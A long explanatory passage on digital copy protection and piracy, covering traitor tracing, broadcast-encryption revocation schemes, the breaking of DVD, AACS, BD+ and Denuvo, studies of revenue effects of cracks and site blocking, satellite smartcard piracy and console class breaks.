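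Traitor tracing, as cryptographers call it, gets around this with partly shared keys. In a simplified version, the broadcaster makes a table with 100 columns of ten keys and gives each decoder one randomly chosen key from every column. It then splits the programme's key into 100 parts, assigns each part to a different column, and encrypts it separately under each of that column's ten keys. Every decoder can recover all the parts, and the broadcaster makes 1,000 short encryptions however many people subscribe.

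If two subscribers mix their keys in a pirate decoder to avoid being identified, one of them must have supplied at least 50 of the decoder's 100 keys. An innocent subscriber will match about ten by chance and almost never 50, so the broadcaster can identify a culprit from its records. Ten conspirators would be much harder to identify, because each need supply only ten keys. A broadcaster that expects large conspiracies therefore has to issue more keys and send longer messages.

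These methods catch subscribers who share keys, but not those who record the programme and share the recording, which exposes no keys. When Chor and colleagues wrote in 1994, a pirate who wanted to supply thousands of people with decrypted programmes usually needed a costly distribution operation, so keys were the more natural thing to leak. File-sharing networks later made recordings cheap to distribute too.

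To trace a recording, the publisher has to fingerprint the picture itself. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) proposed doing this with forensic marks. The disc stores part of certain frames in two slightly different versions, and each player can decrypt only one of the two. The versions that appear in a recording form a pattern that identifies the player. Thirty marked frames give more than a billion possible patterns, and the publisher can read the pattern even from a badly degraded recording. A pirate with one player sees only one version of each frame, so can't tell which frames are marked.

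Biddle and colleagues had worried that pirates could damage such marks by combining several copies. Kocher and colleagues calculated what would happen if pirates combined the output of four players, out of a billion in use. If each player has an even chance of receiving either version of a marked frame, there is a one in 16 chance that none of a given group of four received the version in the pirated copy. Each marked frame therefore rules out one in 16 of the possible groups. With marks in 1 per cent of the frames of a 90-minute film (1,620 frames), the studio could identify all four players with a probability above 99.9999999 per cent.

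If the calculation is right, collusion is a smaller problem than Biddle and colleagues feared. But the marks identify only players, and a pirate can buy a player for cash or use somebody else's. The marks may therefore be more useful for deciding which players to cut off than for taking anyone to court.

### Cutting off broken devices

A disc player with no internet connection can't receive a message telling it to stop working, but publishers can encrypt the films on new discs so that only players that haven't been revoked can open them. Cryptographers call this broadcast encryption. The publisher encrypts each film once, under a fresh key. The disc also carries a header containing that key, encrypted separately for each of several groups of players. Any player in one of these groups can recover the key and play the film.

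The groups have to cover every good player and leave out every revoked one. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes two efficient ways to arrange the groups, both of which place the players at the ends of a tree's branches. With eight players, the tree splits them into two fours, then into pairs, then into single players. In the simpler scheme, called Complete Subtree, the full set of eight and each of these smaller groups has its own key. Every player stores four keys: its own, its pair's, its four's and the one all eight share.

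If no player has been broken, the header needs only one encryption of the film's key, under the key that all eight players share. If the publisher revokes player 3, it can't use any key that player 3 holds, so it encrypts the film's key three times, under the key shared by players 1 and 2, player 4's own key, and the key shared by players 5 to 8. If it also revokes player 6, it needs four encryptions, one for players 1 and 2, one for player 4, one for player 5, and one for players 7 and 8. In general, with N players and r revoked, each player stores log₂ N + 1 keys and the header needs at most r × log₂(N/r) encryptions.

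The other scheme, Subset Difference, also has keys for groups of the form "this branch except for that smaller branch". To revoke player 3 of eight, the publisher needs only one encryption, using the key for "all eight players except player 3". Each player now belongs to far more groups, but it can calculate most of their keys from a smaller set of secrets. It stores ½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1 secrets, or seven for eight players. The header needs at most 2r − 1 encryptions, whatever the total number of players, and about 1.25r on average in simulations.

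The savings are much greater with about a million players (2²⁰, or 1,048,576). The figures for the two tree schemes below are upper limits.

| | One key per player | Complete Subtree | Subset Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets stored in each player | 1 | 21 | 211 |
| Encryptions with 1 player revoked | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1 |
| Encryptions with 1,000 revoked | 1,047,576 | about 10,000 | 1,999 |
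| Encryptions with 10,000 revoked | 1,038,576 | about 67,000 | 19,999 |

DVD Audio set aside three megabytes on each disc for revocation data. Naor and colleagues estimated that the method then in use could revoke about 10,000 devices in that space, while theirs could revoke about 250,000. Part of the gain came from revoking large groups efficiently, such as all the devices from one manufacturer. By these estimates, the number of revoked devices need not be a serious technical limit.

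A more basic limit of revocation is that it protects only future works. Suppose a studio releases a film on disc in January, a pirate breaks a player in March, and the studio revokes that player before releasing another film in June. The broken player can still open the January discs, because their headers still allow it and the studio can't change millions of discs in people's homes. It can't open the June film, though another player that has been broken but not revoked still can.

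Suppose the studio traces and revokes the player used for each leak, so the pirates lose a $200 player each time. If a million people download the film, that costs a fiftieth of a cent per person. Revocation discourages leaks only if breaking another player is difficult, players are hard to buy anonymously, or the pirates fear prosecution.

A flaw shared by every player of a popular model is harder to deal with, because revoking the model would cut off everyone who bought one. Kocher and colleagues thought DVD protection would probably have failed even with better cryptography, because consumers would not have tolerated the revocation of a major manufacturer.

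### Renewing the protection with each release

Kocher and colleagues wanted publishers to be able to repair a shared flaw without making customers throw away their players. They worked at Cryptography Research, a security company in San Francisco. Markoff (2003), in *Plan Would Use Software, Not Devices, to Fight Piracy*, a report in the New York Times, presented their proposal as an attempt to find a middle ground between Hollywood and Silicon Valley. The company sold security consulting and held patents on the techniques, so it was hardly a neutral party. (It did urge readers to check all security claims carefully, including its own.)

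The proposal was to move the security rules from the player to the disc. Every player would contain a simple interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and every film would come with its own security code. When someone pressed play, the code would check the player's model, software version and connected equipment to determine whether to decrypt the film. It could also play the film at lower quality on a player with doubtful security, or prompt the owner to install an update first. Kocher and colleagues estimated that a basic version would add only a few cents to the cost of making a mass-market player.

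If pirates found a flaw in one player model, the studio could write code for its next film that worked around the flaw, and owners of that model could keep watching. Studios could not do this with DVDs because the system's rules were fixed in the players, and any repair would have made every existing player obsolete.

Kocher and colleagues also thought their system would correct a bad incentive. DVD manufacturers paid for security but lost nothing when it failed, and some seemed to weaken their players on purpose to attract buyers. Cryptography Research eventually stopped auditing DVD products because vendors had no interest in fixing problems and wanted proof that their products were not the least secure on the market. If studios could withhold their newest or best-quality films from badly protected players, manufacturers would have a reason to improve security.

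Kocher and colleagues had "little optimism" that any complete protection system, including their own, would survive the life of a successful format, but they denied that this made protection pointless. They compared copy protection with credit cards, whose magnetic stripes were fundamentally insecure. Card companies still kept fraud below 0.1 per cent of transactions, according to a Visa press release from 2001, by watching for suspicious purchases and blocking cards. They could have reduced fraud further, but only by refusing more honest customers and losing money. On this view, studios should likewise spend more on security until the extra spending costs more than the piracy it prevents.

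The comparison works better for players than for films. A bank that discovers a stolen card can cancel it to stop further purchases. A studio that discovers a broken player can do much the same for future releases, but it can't cancel a film that is already online. A single undetected leak may cost the studio a large share of the film's remaining sales, whereas an undetected fraud costs the bank one purchase. Kocher and colleagues conceded that no technology can prevent further copying once someone has removed a work's protection, and that better players alone would not solve piracy over file-sharing networks.

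Renewal could still help a studio with many films considerably. If pirates must break the protection again for every new film, each may stay protected for some time, which is what the delay defence requires. Renewal would help less with older films, which Kocher and colleagues expected pirates to copy more often.

How long each delay lasted would depend on how quickly each side could respond to the other. A studio has to find out how its last film leaked, write new code and test it on every kind of player before it presses the next disc. Once the disc is on sale, the studio can't change that code, and pirates can study it for as long as they like.

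## What happened to protected films, music and games after 2002

After 2002, film studios replaced DVD's broken copy protection with a stronger system, while record labels gave up protecting downloads. PC game publishers bought protection that they hoped would last for the few weeks in which a new game earns most of its money.

### Films on disc

DVD players went on sale in Japan in late 1996. In October 1999 a few hobbyists, including a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, released a program that decrypted the discs. The encryption had lasted about three years, and the people who broke it had hardly any money. Film studios won a court order against an American magazine that had published the program, but by then copies were all over the web. The licensing body could have revoked a player's key by leaving it off future discs, but that would not have helped, because within weeks hobbyists had found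 ways to open discs without relying on any particular player's key.

The copy protection on DVDs failed completely, yet American spending on them kept rising until about the middle of the 2000s. Nobody knows how many more discs the studios would have sold if the protection had worked, but most customers kept paying for films they could have copied with a free program. The slow internet connections that Biddle and colleagues described in 2002 were probably part of the reason.

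The studios' next system, AACS, protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, which reached shops in the first half of 2006. Having learned from the DVD, its designers arranged the players' keys by the Subset Difference method, which let them cut off a compromised player using little disc space. That December, about eight months after the first discs went on sale, a pseudonymous hobbyist published a program for copying them, though its users needed a separate key for each film. In February 2007, other hobbyists found a single key that unlocked every disc then on the market.

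A fair test of revocation came in April 2007, when the consortium that ran AACS revoked the player software behind the leaks. Owners of that software had to install an update before they could watch new films. The first discs to shut out the old software were due in shops on 22 May, but pirates could already copy them by 17 May, so this round of revocation did not protect the new films.

The scheme was efficient enough, but the consortium needed months to identify a leak, update honest customers' software and press new discs, while its opponents needed days. The consortium's lawyers also sent letters demanding that websites remove the leaked key. The key was only 32 characters long, and annoyed internet users responded by posting it on a huge number of pages.

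Blu-ray also included BD+, a system descended from the design that Kocher and colleagues had proposed. It let studios put new security code on each disc. In 2007 one industry analyst predicted that nobody would break it for ten years. The first discs with BD+ appeared that autumn, and by March 2008 a company in Antigua was selling a program that copied them. Studios could still write new code for later discs, and the company then had to update its program. Kocher and colleagues had expected this pattern, but they had hoped each new version of the code would take longer to break.

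### Music without locks

The labels were in a worse position than the studios because they had been selling unprotected copies all along. Ordinary music CDs carry no encryption, and any home computer can turn one into files. In a February 2007 open letter, *Thoughts on Music*, Apple's chief executive Steve Jobs pointed out that online shops had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the labels had sold more than 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs. Apple had an interest in making this point, as European regulators were pressing it to open its protection system to rivals. Protecting downloads could do little to keep songs off file-sharing networks when the same songs were sold unprotected on CD.

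In 2005, Sony BMG put copy-protection software on some of its CDs. The software installed itself on customers' computers, hid there and left them open to attack, while people who downloaded the same albums illegally avoided it. After a researcher exposed the software, the company recalled the discs and faced several lawsuits.

EMI began selling downloads without copy protection through Apple in 2007. By early 2008 all four major labels were selling them through at least one store, and in January 2009 Apple announced that it would remove copy protection from its whole music catalogue.

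In *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, Vernik, Purohit and Desai (2011) used a mathematical model of a market, without sales data, to explain why dropping protection might reduce piracy. In the model, a customer can buy a CD, buy a download or steal the song. Protection makes the download less useful, so it competes only weakly with the CD. Without protection, the two products become closer substitutes, their sellers cut prices, and some people who would have stolen the song buy it instead. The model also shows that less piracy does not always mean more profit for the label, because the lower prices apply to everyone.

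The best data come from Laurina Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018). The four labels dropped protection at different times, so Zhang could compare albums that had lost it with albums that still had it. For example, Warner's sales while its albums were still protected indicated roughly how EMI's would have moved if EMI had kept protection. Across almost 6,000 albums, digital sales rose by about 10 per cent after a label removed protection. Nearly all the benefit went to the less popular albums, whose sales rose by about 30 per cent, while the best-selling ones gained nothing. Zhang's explanation is that sharing helps people discover obscure music, whereas most people already know the hits.

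The labels chose their own dates, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, and some of the extra downloads may have replaced CDs. But if protection on downloads had been holding back much piracy, sales of the hits should have fallen, and Zhang found no sign of this. The result fits the business advice in the 2002 paper fairly well. It is weaker evidence about works that start out with no unprotected copy in circulation, because these songs had usually leaked from CDs already, so protecting the downloads didn't delay piracy.

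### What a delay is worth to a game

A new PC game is a better test of the delay defence. There is often no unprotected version to copy, most sales come early, and hobbyists keep public lists of which games they have broken and when. Since 2014, many large publishers have bought their protection from Denuvo, an Austrian company now owned by the security firm Irdeto. For most of that time, breaking Denuvo on one game did not break it on the next, and a cracker (someone who removes a game's protection) might need months for each.

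In *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (2025), William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used this record to estimate how much revenue an early crack costs. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 protected games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

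Volckmann used the unpredictable timing of cracks to separate a crack's effect on revenue from the game's popularity. One game might be cracked in its first week and a similar one only after months, depending on the whims and luck of a few crackers. If the timing is unrelated to how well a game is selling, then games of the same age that are still uncracked show roughly what the cracked ones would have earned.

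Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that Volckmann instead used the number of user reviews on Steam and the number of people playing as proxies for sales. These are sensible proxies because Steam accepts reviews only from people with the game on their account, and its player counts usually exclude people playing pirated copies. They would be misleading if a crack changed how often buyers write reviews or how long they keep playing.

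Volckmann estimates that a game loses about 20 per cent of its revenue if a crack appears in the first week, about 5 per cent if it appears after six weeks, and close to nothing if it appears after twelve.

Press reports gave different averages. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes the paper's abstract, which gives an average fall in total revenue of 20 per cent when a crack comes very early. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes Volckmann's finding that Denuvo protects revenue by "a mean of 15% and a median of 20%". heise online's *Games* gives the same figures for losses in the first twelve weeks. A mean below the median suggests that a minority of games lost much less than the rest, or nothing. So 20 per cent is a fair figure for a typical early crack, but a publisher with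 many games should perhaps budget for a smaller average loss.

The estimates fit the simple formula for delay, in which a crack costs the publisher a fixed share of the sales still to come. If a crack on the first day costs 20 per cent of total sales and a crack after six weeks costs 5 per cent, then three quarters of sales must come in the first six weeks, so remaining sales halve about every three weeks. After twelve weeks a sixteenth of sales would be left, and a crack would cost a fifth of that, or 1.25 per cent of the total, which is close to Volckmann's figure of nearly zero.

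For a game that would earn $50 million on PC, a crack in the first week costs the publisher $10 million, and delaying the crack by six weeks saves $7.5 million of that. That saving can pay for a good deal of protection, which explains why publishers kept buying Denuvo even though they knew crackers would eventually break it.

Volckmann's design cannot show whether the publishers would have done better without Denuvo. Every game in his sample had it, so the sales of both cracked and uncracked games excluded customers who refuse to buy protected games or who dislike the way it slows their computers. The FPS Review applied the 20 per cent loss to games that launch without protection as well, but the comparison doesn't support that, because an unprotected game might sell to some of those customers. If crackers work hardest on the games that most people want, the timing of cracks is also not wholly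 random, and some of the measured loss might reflect the way sales of hits decline after launch.

According to heise online, Volckmann thought publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at very little cost, and perhaps gain some sales from people who hate it.

### Denuvo in 2026

People had declared Denuvo both invincible and finished before. In January 2016 the founder of a Chinese cracking group warned that there might soon be no free games anywhere. By October 2017 crackers were breaking the protection on new games within hours of release. Denuvo then improved, and for several years most pirates again had to wait for cracks.

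Late in 2025 hobbyists developed a bypass that left Denuvo in place and worked on many games with little extra effort. *Resident Evil Requiem* leaked within hours of its official release in early 2026, and TorrentFreak, a news site about file-sharing, described release-day bypasses of *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* soon afterwards. People also defeated the protection on older games that had gone uncracked for a long time. TechSpot reported that one group, DenuvOwO, was putting out dozens of releases a day.

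Maruccia wrote in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that by the spring pirates could get every known game with Denuvo for free, except a few virtual-reality titles that still lacked a proper release. His source was a list kept by hobbyists rather than an audit, but they have little reason to exaggerate to one another about which games they can play.

At first, people who used the bypass had to switch off important security features in Windows, which left their computers open to malicious software. The bypass also ran badly on many machines with Intel processors. TorrentFreak spoke to a well-known distributor of pirated games who had refused to offer releases that used the bypass until its developers removed some of the riskier steps. Other pirates preferred to wait for an ordinary crack.

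Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated protection for the affected games and promised that the updates would not slow the games down. Meanwhile, the older kind of cracking also sped up. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that an anonymous cracker known as voices38 released five cracks on a single day in September.

Denuvo sued the game hacker voices38 in a Californian federal court on 14 September under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo asked for damages and for an order covering past, present and future games. Denuvo did not know the hacker's identity, only a handful of account names on Discord, Reddit and Steam. voices38 replied on Reddit that everything would continue as normal.

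The lawsuit did frighten one group, DenuvOwO, which disbanded within two weeks even though Denuvo had not named it as a defendant. The group had produced bypasses for more than 60 major titles, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026). Sobiraj also passed on a forum user's guess that others could easily take over the work, because the group had included its source code with its releases.

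In October, the racing game *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* came out with a new version of Denuvo that stopped the general bypass, according to *Korsan oyunlara darbe* on the Turkish site DonanımHaber, although Irdeto made no public statement. The site also reported that about 60 games had become uncrackable as a result. Pirates would still have kept the copies they already had.

The new version lasted about three weeks before a group calling itself ARTIFACT released bypasses for *Galactic Racer* and another game with the latest protection, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взломы для Star Wars*. PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом Denuvo для Dragon Quest Monsters* reports that the same group cracked a new *Dragon Quest Monsters* game on its release day, around the beginning of December.

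The court case was going slowly. Van der Sar recounts in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by late November, Discord had returned a record of a deleted account with no email or internet address. Reddit had raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve, which owns Steam, gave details of seven accounts, each with a different email address, and billing data from several countries, but none of it led to a name. Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days. Meanwhile, voices38 had released more cracks, including one for *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after that game came out.

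### What is left of the delay defence

Volckmann's figures allow a rough estimate of what these events cost. If remaining sales halve every three weeks and piracy takes a fifth of those left after a crack, a publisher loses 20 per cent of its revenue when its game is cracked on release day and 10 per cent when it is cracked three weeks later. The makers of *Galactic Racer* apparently got those three weeks. On these assumptions, Irdeto's update would have halved their loss, even though it failed within a month.

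But the estimate may be too high for 2026, because Volckmann studied cracks that anyone could install without lowering their computer's defences. A bypass that deters half the would-be pirates should cost the publisher less, so publishers who can't stop a bypass might still benefit if it stays unpleasant to use. By spring, though, the bypass's developers were already making it less unpleasant.

Sales of *Phantom Blade Zero* can't settle the matter. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* puts them at more than 4 million copies by early November. That total includes consoles, and we can't know how many copies the game would have sold if it had been cracked on the first day, or never.

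Since 2026, a single bypass has been able to open many games. Before that, each game needed its own crack, and the few people skilled enough to make one could not keep up with all the new releases, so some games stayed protected for their twelve weeks because nobody had got round to them. With a general bypass, Irdeto has to repair the protection for all the games at once, and the time until the next bypass then starts for all of them together. Park and Scotchmer saw this danger in shared protection systems.

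So the delay defence still holds, but in a weaker form. It now depends on whether Irdeto can issue new versions faster than a few volunteers can defeat them, rather than on how hard a particular game is to break. In late 2026 the volunteers needed about three weeks. If Irdeto can ship a new version with each big release, that delay is worth having. If it needs six months, as it seems to have done between the spring and October, most games released in the meantime will launch with protection that annoys buyers without delaying piracy.

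### Going after the networks, and competing with them

Publishers can also make leaked copies harder to find without removing them. In the 2002 paper's terms, this means attacking search and transmission. Since the early 2010s, British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites, and Brett Danaher and co-authors have measured the effects.

The study used records of the websites that a large panel of British users visited. The blocking should have had little effect on people who had never used the blocked sites, so their behaviour showed how legal and illegal viewing would have changed without it. Any effect should have been larger for people who had used the blocked sites more.

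The results depended on how many sites the courts ordered providers to block at once. When providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites and did not use legal ones more. In November 2014 providers blocked 53 sites. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) found that visits to those sites fell by about 90 per cent, with no matching rise at unblocked ones. Total piracy among the affected users fell by 22 per cent, and their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6 per cent. The research centre behind the study took funding from the film industry, which is a reason for caution, but the team also publicised the failure of the Pirate Bay block, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to please its funders.

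The 2014 blocks worked even though the leaked films were all still available and a determined user could get around a block in a few minutes. Many people wouldn't spend those few minutes when a subscription was easy to buy. This contradicts the strict claim that one copy is enough. In Park and Scotchmer's model, as extended to sharing, the blocks raised d, the effort of finding someone else's copy. Blocking a single site seems to have left d quite low, because users could search for another, and d seems to have risen only when many sites were blocked at once.

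The legal service also has to be available, or some people will pirate instead. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's online shop after a quarrel over terms. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) found that piracy of NBC's programmes rose about 11 per cent more than piracy of other networks' programmes, which remained on sale. They found no rise in sales of NBC's DVDs. The protection on the programmes and the networks that carried pirated copies were the same in November and December, and the only change was whether customers could easily pay.

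Music went furthest in this direction. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, found that people who streamed songs on Spotify pirated less but also bought less, with about one track sale lost for every 137 streams. At the prices of the time, 137 streams paid the industry about 96 cents and a track sale about 82 cents, so streaming revenue roughly offset the lost sales, while piracy also fell. Copy protection returned to music with subscription services such as Spotify, which encrypts its streams. Hardly anyone complained, probably because subscribers do not expect to keep a copy.

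Piracy is still widespread. MUSO, a London company that tracks pirate sites and sells anti-piracy services, counted 216 billion visits in 2024, down from 229 billion in 2023. Television had the largest share, while music had only about 14 billion visits. Visits are a crude measure, because one person may click through several sites to find one episode, and MUSO can't track private file sharing. Still, the gap between television and music is large. A music subscriber gets nearly every song from one service, while someone who wants to follow a dozen television series legally may need four or five subscriptions.

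### How the 2002 predictions turned out

Biddle and colleagues were right about leaks. DVD encryption, AACS, BD+ and Denuvo were all broken, and each time anyone who looked for copies could find them. Breaking them did not take a rich or powerful opponent. The paper's rough estimate that such systems hold for months to years fits DVD encryption and AACS, but some Denuvo games lasted only hours.

The paper was less accurate about what the law could do to the networks. It predicted that services with a worldwide index would suffer severe setbacks, and many did. American courts had put Grokster and LimeWire out of business by the end of 2010. But new indexes kept replacing the old ones, so most people never had to go back to swapping files with friends. The paper also treated legal action mainly as a way to shut networks down, while the British evidence suggests that just making them harder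 to reach can be worthwhile, as long as lawful services are easy to use.

Compulsory detectors never had a full trial, because Senator Hollings's bill failed. The closest equivalent is a watermark in the soundtracks of some films, which the AACS licence has required every new Blu-ray player to detect since 2012. It lasted much longer than the "days" that the paper predicted for such hardware. But it did little to stop piracy, for the other reason given in the paper, which is that people can play copied films on devices without a detector, such as computers and television boxes.

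The advice to compete on convenience and low cost has the most mixed record. It was excellent advice for music, and judging by Zhang's figures, the labels could have taken it years earlier. It was probably wrong, or at least incomplete, for a big game in its first weeks, if Volckmann is right that a month or two of working protection saves more than a tenth of the revenue. Biddle and colleagues assumed that an illegal copy would already be available when the customer came to buy. That was true of most songs, but many Denuvo games before 2026 had no illegal copy until the publisher had made most of its money.

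## Which breaks spread from one device to the rest

A film, song or game is the same on every customer's machine, so cracking one player was enough to release it to everybody. Other locks protect things that differ between devices, or things that nobody can copy. A single break of such a lock may be a disaster or may hardly matter, and people who agree about the history of the DVD can still disagree about which to expect.

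### The secret and the way of getting at it

In their September 2002 exchange on the cryptography mailing list, Biddle was thinking of secrets that differ between machines, while Wagner was thinking of a hit song, which can spread freely once a copy leaves any one machine.

In theory, the other machines could refuse to play the leaked song. The anonymous poster who began the exchange said critics such as the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson suspected Microsoft of planning this, with lists of illicit files for every Palladium machine to find and destroy. Biddle denied it, writing that a DRM scheme built on Palladium could enforce a blacklist inside its own vault but not in anyone else's. He also thought Palladium might run on a hacked machine without detecting the hack, in which case a publisher wouldn't know to revoke that machine.

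A month later the same mailing list discussed whether other people could repeat a break. Microsoft had announced that Palladium would not defend against hardware attacks by the person in control of the machine. The cryptographer Adam Back thought it made little sense to spend so much effort on software defences and almost none on hardware if the owner was the threat. Rick Wash, writing from a University of Michigan address, defended the choice. He argued that someone who writes a program that breaks a computer can give it to everyone, including people with no skill, while published instructions for a hardware attack help only readers competent enough to follow them. Wash conceded that the difficulty of repeating a hardware attack was not much help for DRM, since one skilled person can release the song.

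Another poster, who signed as alan, objected that Palladium would do nothing about ordinary software flaws, so people would keep writing attacks that anybody could run. Hardware attacks do spread more slowly, but a designer benefits from that only if the software attacks are blocked as well.

### How much escapes

Suppose n devices all guard one global secret, and attackers break each device with probability p, independently of the others. The secret stays safe only if every device remains unbroken, which has probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a million devices and p of 1 in 100,000, a leak is 99.995 per cent likely. If the maker halves p, a leak is still more than 99 per cent likely. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent, the maker would have to cut p a thousandfold.

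The expected number of broken devices is np, which comes to only 10 out of a million, or 0.001 per cent. If each device holds its owner's medical records under its own key, then about ten people lose their privacy and everyone else keeps it. (The average hides something if the attackers can choose, because they will prefer a film star's records to a plumber's.)

Physical capacity, such as computing time, is even more contained. Thieves can copy the ten sets of medical records and sell them many times, while ten freed computers do only ten computers' worth of work. Their owners can rent them out over the internet, but two customers who share a machine equally each get half its time.

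The difference matters most when the lock is mediocre. Suppose attackers can break 1% of a million devices. A lock protecting a global secret then fails, because one broken device is enough to release the secret. If the lock instead limits the use of each device's capacity, attackers gain 10,000 devices and the other 990,000 stay under control. That might be good enough, depending on what somebody could do with 10,000.

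All of this assumes that breaks are independent. If they are, the number of broken devices will stay close to ten, and the chance of more than 30 is less than one in ten million. A class break ruins the calculation, because a flaw that opens one device opens them all. Let q be the chance that somebody finds such a flaw, and suppose for the moment that every owner then uses it. The expected number of freed devices becomes

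qn + (1 − q)np.

If q is 1 per cent, the expected number of broken devices is about 10,010, of which separate breaks contribute ten. This average is misleading because the likely outcomes are either about ten broken devices or the full million. Class breaks account for more of the expected loss than separate breaks whenever q is larger than p, which is 1 in 100,000 here. That would be a very low chance of a serious design flaw in a complicated product. The maker can learn a good deal about p from a long record of isolated breaks, but very little about q.

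| What the lock protects | After ten separate breaks | After a class break that every owner uses |
|---|---|---|
| The same film on a million devices | Anyone can have the film | Anyone can have the film |
| Different records on each device | Ten sets of records are exposed | A million sets are exposed |
| Computing time | Ten devices' worth is free | A million devices' worth is free |

Not every owner will use a class break. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, thinks the vast majority of players don't have the time or attention span to break into a console. If a fraction a of owners use the break, it frees about aqn devices on average. If a is 2 per cent and q is 1 per cent, that is 200 out of a million, still twenty times as many as the separate breaks free. The maker therefore wants q to be low, but if that isn't possible, it may still be able to limit a by making the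 break a nuisance to use.

### Satellite television cards

Satellite companies in the 1990s put the expensive descrambling circuit in a set-top box and the secrets in a smartcard, which they could replace more cheaply after a break. According to *Copyright and DRM*, pirates would be selling clones of a new card within months. A card cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so operators were reluctant to issue new ones more than once a year. Pirates could therefore sell working clones for much of the year.

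The break spread easily to other homes. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer the card used by Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster. That was more than any one viewer would pay to watch football, but spread over 10,000 forged cards it came to $10.50 each. By the middle of 1995 Sky was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards. Most of them came by mail order from Dublin, because Ireland had not yet made forging them illegal.

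One operator lost its master keys without anybody attacking a card. A curious buyer of a second-hand computer looked through its disk and recovered the operator's whole subscriber management system, including the keys. Enthusiasts used the keys to write software that replaced the card entirely and ignored any order to switch off. The formula for leaks counts only customers' devices, so its estimate is too low for any global secret that is also stored on office computers.

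A copied film plays forever, but a forged satellite TV card is useful only while it can decrypt new broadcasts, so satellite pirates had to keep defeating the operators' countermeasures. The operators bought pirate cards, studied them and sent out signals that genuine cards handled correctly and forgeries did not. One European system also had a revocation tree, similar to the one Naor and colleagues later described for discs. With ten million customers, the operator could change the master key for everyone except a revoked card by sending fewer than fifty messages.

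If the operator waited to disable a pirate's cards until he had driven out his competitors, the counterattack could disappoint more of his customers at once and do more damage to his reputation. But a pirate left alone too long might become rich enough to be a lasting problem.

DirecTV, the largest American satellite broadcaster, did this on a large scale on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. According to The Register (2001), pirates who had studied the company's earlier signals predicted that it would be able to disable their cards permanently, and some wondered why it had not done so in November. The January attack destroyed the cards of nearly everyone who relied on that generation of hack. Estimates of the number vary widely. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats one estimate of 100,000 cards, or 98 per cent of the hackers' ability to steal the signal,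 and another, from Wired, of tens of thousands. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands. According to Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back*, DirecTV claimed about 9.5 million subscribers at the time, so 100,000 cards would be about one for every 95 paying households.

Satellite television is a one-way broadcast, so DirecTV could not tell whether a particular person was using a hacked card, but it could destroy the card through the same signal the person was stealing.

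The victory was temporary, and DirecTV's own spokesman called the method "a short-term solution". Hackers told journalists that workarounds would take some weeks, and Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* later found dozens of websites selling them. Hacked versions of the company's next card were already on sale before the strike.

The operators eventually beat the card forgers with better hardware and ruthlessness. They built secret encryption methods into the circuits of the card's chip, so only a handful of laboratories could reverse-engineer it, and then hired many of those laboratories as consultants. They sued the main commercial pirates into bankruptcy or had them jailed. When the British authorities declined to prosecute Cary, Sky prosecuted him privately, and when he escaped from an open prison, Sky's detectives tracked him to New Zealand.

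The break spread to a whole class of devices, but it had to travel on physical cards, which helped the operators a good deal. Somebody had to make, advertise and post the cards, and lawyers could trace those people and take legal action against them.

### Consoles

A games console limits the effect of a leak in a way that a DVD player does not, because it normally runs only software that its maker has approved. The owner of an unbroken console can't play a pirated game even if the file is all over the internet. One broken console may be enough to leak the game, but the number of pirates on that type of machine can't be larger than the number of broken consoles. If the lock is good, the publisher's main problem is therefore how many consoles get broken, rather than whether the game leaks at all.

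A console's copy protection limits the spread of a copied game only as long as nothing else can run the game. If the game also runs in a browser, people can play it without a console whose protection has been broken. In the autumn of 2026, hobbyists were using AI programming tools to rebuild older games, including the original *Halo*, to run on phones and in web browsers. Barr reports that Xbox was worried or interested enough to set up a new division.

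The first Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in March 2017, had a class break. In April 2018, security researchers disclosed a flaw in a part of its processor that no update could change. According to Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026), the flaw affected all consoles first sold in 2017 and some from 2018, and owners could exploit it without an extra chip. Nintendo had sold more than 14 million consoles by the time the flaw became public.

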